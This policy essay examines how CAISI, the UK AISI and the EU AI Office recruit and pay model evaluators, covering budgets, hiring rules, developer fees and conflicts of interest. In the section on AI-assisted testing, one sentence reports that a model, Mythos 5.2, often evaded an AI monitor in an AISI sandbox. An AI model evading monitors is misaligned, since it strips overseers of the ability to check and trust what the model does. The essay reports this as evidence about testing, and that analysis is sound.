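Shares widen the gap further. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Ignoring dilution, an employee who received $300,000 of shares when the company was worth a quarter of that would now hold $1.2 million. AISI's top package is still the £145,000 advertised in 2025 (IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*), because the base salary has risen by £5,835 but the technical allowance has fallen by the same amount.

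### Citizenship, clearances and waiting

Someone willing to take the pay cut may still not be eligible. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the call for the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027, requires EU citizenship, two EU languages and a pass in a standard entry test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to six. Applicants only enter a database, which officials consult when a post becomes vacant. Three of the four job profiles are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the office will probably gain far fewer than 40 people who can test a model.

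Recruitment takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Officials also feel pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, though apparently no rule requires it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many people in it preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

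CAISI hires only US citizens for posts like the one advertised in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. A specialist in its chemical and biological tests also needs clearance for some of the government's most sensitive intelligence, according to another NIST advertisement. Applicants for a research post must show a record of peer-reviewed work in a résumé of at most two pages, and a degree doesn't count toward the required experience.

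NIST advertised that CAISI post under direct-hire authority, which lets it recruit without ranking every applicant, because it had a "severe shortage of candidates". This speeds up hiring but doesn't raise the salary.

The same advertisement warns that a new employee may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". When the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce in February 2025, many recent AI hires were still on probation and therefore easier to dismiss, as Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* points out.

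CAISI's senior staff are no more secure in their jobs. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns as the center's director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. That would be a serious loss for a small center, even if all three kept working on AI.

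### How AISI hired faster

AISI avoided several of these obstacles by design. It can employ people of almost any nationality in many technical roles. Its researchers are paid outside the civil service's usual framework for digital specialists, and the technical allowance makes up almost half of the top package, which would otherwise be about $101,000. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like "great startups within government".

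AISI also attracts researchers with early access to models, plenty of computing power, and the freedom to choose research projects and publish. CAISI can offer some of this, but officials have told it to pause its public reports, which may make researchers who want to publish hesitate to join.

AISI also aimed to hire people with experience at frontier developers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* says that within three months AISI had hired people with a combined 50 years of such experience. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical.

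Security clearance remains a barrier. The 2025 AISI post needed a clearance that normally requires at least two years of UK residency, so a researcher arriving from California could not have started immediately.

### What ten million dollars buys

If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits, office space and support, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. If competing with developers on pay raised that cost to $1 million, the appropriation would pay for ten people.

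The $250,000 figure is probably too low for experienced staff. In spring 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that an employee with a salary of $195,200 costs the government about $350,000 in total, or 1.8 times the salary. At that ratio, $250,000 covers an employee with a salary of about $139,000, near the bottom of CAISI's salary range. At $350,000 each, $10 million would pay for 28 people.

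They would still need computing. The Institute for Progress adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then 10% of that total for contractors and 8% of it for computing. At those rates, $10 million a year pays for about 22 people and $680,000 of computing. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards took more than 700,000 chip-hours, so even at $1 per chip-hour, a search of that size on one model would use up the year's computing budget.

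AISI's budget gives a rough check on these numbers. It is just under $90 million for 250 people, or about $360,000 each, including computing.

| Budget | Annual amount | People at $250,000 | People at $350,000 | People at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's regular appropriation | $10 million | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 80 | 57 | 20 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 108 | 77 | 27 |
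| Federation of American Scientists, low | $67 million | 268 | 191 | 67 |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | 336 | 240 | 84 |
| Representative Obernolte | about $100 million | 400 | 285 | 100 |
| Federation of American Scientists, high | $155 million | 620 | 442 | 155 |

The headcounts assume that all the money is spent on staff, which none of these plans proposes. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a center with 80 to 150 technical staff. The center's budget is roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, about what a top developer pays one researcher, but much of it would go to security staff, policy staff, support and computing. The center would also need $155 million to $275 million to set up, and would include a computing facility secure enough to protect a developer's model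 weights from attack by a foreign government.

Obernolte's figure is a judgment, not a detailed cost estimate. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

The Institute for Progress worked from a list of CAISI's assigned tasks and spoke to leading testing organizations. It also estimated that a limited center running basic tests would cost $26 million a year. The president's request for 2027 would roughly cover that, although officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize less than the administration has requested.

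Even $84 million may be too low. The Institute for Progress assumes that many tests can run for years before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them can later move to other work. That seems optimistic because METR finds that time horizons double every few months. A center that must keep writing harder tests needs to retain those engineers and hire others to run the tests.

Staffing would cost less in Europe because salaries are lower there. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the AI Office's safety and compliance units need at least 200 people. If each person earned $120,000 a year and cost 1.8 times that to employ, the total would be about $43 million a year.

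### Is pay the main obstacle?

The top advertised salaries at CAISI and AISI are almost identical, yet AISI has more than three times the staff, so CAISI's pay scale can't explain why it is so much smaller. Most of the difference comes from its smaller budget. With AISI's budget, CAISI could probably hire many more people at its current salaries, unless politics deterred them.

Some senior researchers have also accepted much lower pay to work in government. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Burns left Anthropic to run CAISI, and Simon Möller left Google to join the AI Office's safety unit. Paul Christiano works at CAISI, though developers would presumably pay him far more.

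These examples show that a government can recruit a few excellent people who care strongly about the work. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could fill 150 technical posts. No count includes the people who saw the salary and never applied. Figures on how many candidates decline an offer, and why staff leave, would be more informative than any list of well-known recruits, but none of the three bodies seems to publish them.

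The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress it was hard to recruit testers who could easily make more money elsewhere. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other field but "don't compete" in AI. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. They could have earned more there, but they may also have wanted its research freedom or preferred London.

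Long vacancies can have causes other than the pay gap. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, the AI Office had no head of AI safety for about 18 months before it appointed Delescluse. He had spent two decades in digital policy, so the high pay developers offer researchers probably didn't keep the post empty.

The office's search for a lead scientific adviser is a better example. The job advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), asked for someone to focus on testing and evaluation, work that developers also pay for. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. But the Commission's own procedures contributed to the delay. MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* reports that officials turned to outside candidates only after finding nobody suitable inside the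 EU institutions. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment as enforcement was beginning.

The vacant director's post at CAISI has even less to do with salary. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, blamed the Commerce Department for failing to keep CAISI's leadership stable. A higher salary would do little to reassure candidates who remember what happened to Burns.

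In Washington, the first obstacle to adequate staffing is the total budget, followed by political insecurity. In Brussels, it is low pay combined with restrictive hiring rules. In both places and elsewhere, pay probably matters most for the few people who can find a flaw in a developer's best argument, because developers most want to keep them.

### Paying more, borrowing people and charging developers

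CAISI could already pay some people more. The Institute for Progress says NIST can exceed the usual pay cap by using special pay scales for senior scientists or appointments outside the normal civil service rules. But CAISI could make little use of these options without more money. Raising 20 specialists' pay by $300,000 each would cost $6 million before overheads, which is 60% of CAISI's current appropriation but would be 6% of a $100 million budget.

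Short postings are cheaper. Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and agencies can lend it staff free of charge. The outside experts on the EU's scientific panel also serve two-year terms. But a team of 40 people on two-year tours has to replace 20 every year. If each new person needs three months to learn the work, the team loses an eighth of its time. Departing staff also take with them much of what they learned about a developer's habits.

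Fees on developers could provide steadier funding. If the five developers with CAISI agreements split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue brings in that much in about three and a half hours. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of overseeing them.

But the fee has to be compulsory, or a company could threaten to stop paying after a bad result. The EPIC Act, a bill the Institute for Progress supports, has this weakness. It would create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund CAISI's fellowships and other projects. Private money for a training program seems fairly harmless, but a center that relied on it for core testing would be much like an auditor afraid of losing a client.

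Countries can also share the work. Suppose CAISI and AISI each planned to spend 100 person-weeks on each of the same ten models a year. If they divided the tests equally, each would save 500 person-weeks, or the work of about 11 people for 44 weeks. They would lose the second opinion that separate tests provide, so it would make sense for both to run the most important tests. Developers would also have to let the institutes exchange results on unreleased models, and some tests use secrets that one government can't share with the other.

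A different drawback of sharing work with companies is that they may have a stake in the results. FedScoop describes DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISI, as a tool to help agencies judge risk. Working with Scale saves CAISI the cost of writing hundreds of questions. But Meta, which develops its own AI models, owns nearly half of Scale, so CAISI still needs chemists who can check that the questions are fair and hard enough.

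### Can AI do the testing?

AI tools already do part of the work of evaluating models. AISI's red team builds systems that use language models to attack safeguards automatically. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators must also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. A language model can do a first reading much faster than a person.

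If tools instantly did 80% of an evaluator's work, the evaluator could finish five times as many tests, because only the remaining 20% would take time. Forty people could then do the work of 200. In practice the gain would be smaller, because tests take computing time to run and someone has to check the tools. METR found a similar gap at Anthropic between how much faster staff felt they worked and how much faster the company's models improved.

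The tools would also move costs from salaries to computing, which CAISI's budget barely covers. The best tools come from the companies being tested. A government could test one developer's model with another developer's model or with an open one, but open models are some months behind the best closed models. A tester that relied on an older model might miss the abilities it was looking for.

Testers also don't know how far they can trust an AI's judgment of another AI, since Mythos 5.2 often evaded an AI monitor in AISI's weakest sandbox. Finding out how much an AI tool misses takes experienced people, so these tools will probably reduce a government's need for junior evaluators sooner than its need for senior ones.

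### When testers come from developers, or hope to join them

Evaluators hired from developers bring expertise, but also loyalties, friendships and sometimes shares in their former employer. Suppose an evaluator earning $197,200 a year still holds $2 million of a former employer's stock. If approval of a new model raised the share price by 10%, the evaluator would gain $200,000, more than a year's salary. Evaluators can also be too harsh on a former employer's rivals, or on an employer they left in anger.

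NIST requires new CAISI research staff to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and then every year. The AI Office's new posts are also subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Officials can learn from a disclosure that an employee owns shares in an AI developer, but someone still has to make the employee sell them or stay out of cases involving that company. Shares are easier to sell once the developer is publicly listed, and staff who have sold theirs may find a government salary easier to accept.

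Future jobs are harder to regulate. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to embarrass it, and disclosure forms don't record that hope. A government could bar departing staff from working for developers for a year or two, but this would discourage applicants who plan to work in government only briefly, unless the government paid them during the gap. Paying one person on $197,200 through a one-year gap would cost about as much as employing them for another year.

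A ban on hiring from developers would be worse, because it would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. If the worry about Burns was a conflict of interest, he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. That would have been awkward for a director, since Anthropic's models are among the most important CAISI tests, but it would be easy for most other staff if the center were large enough. A team of ten biologists can keep the two who used to work at Anthropic off a review of Claude. If those two are the team's only biologists, it must either let them judge their former colleagues' work or give the review to people who know less biology.
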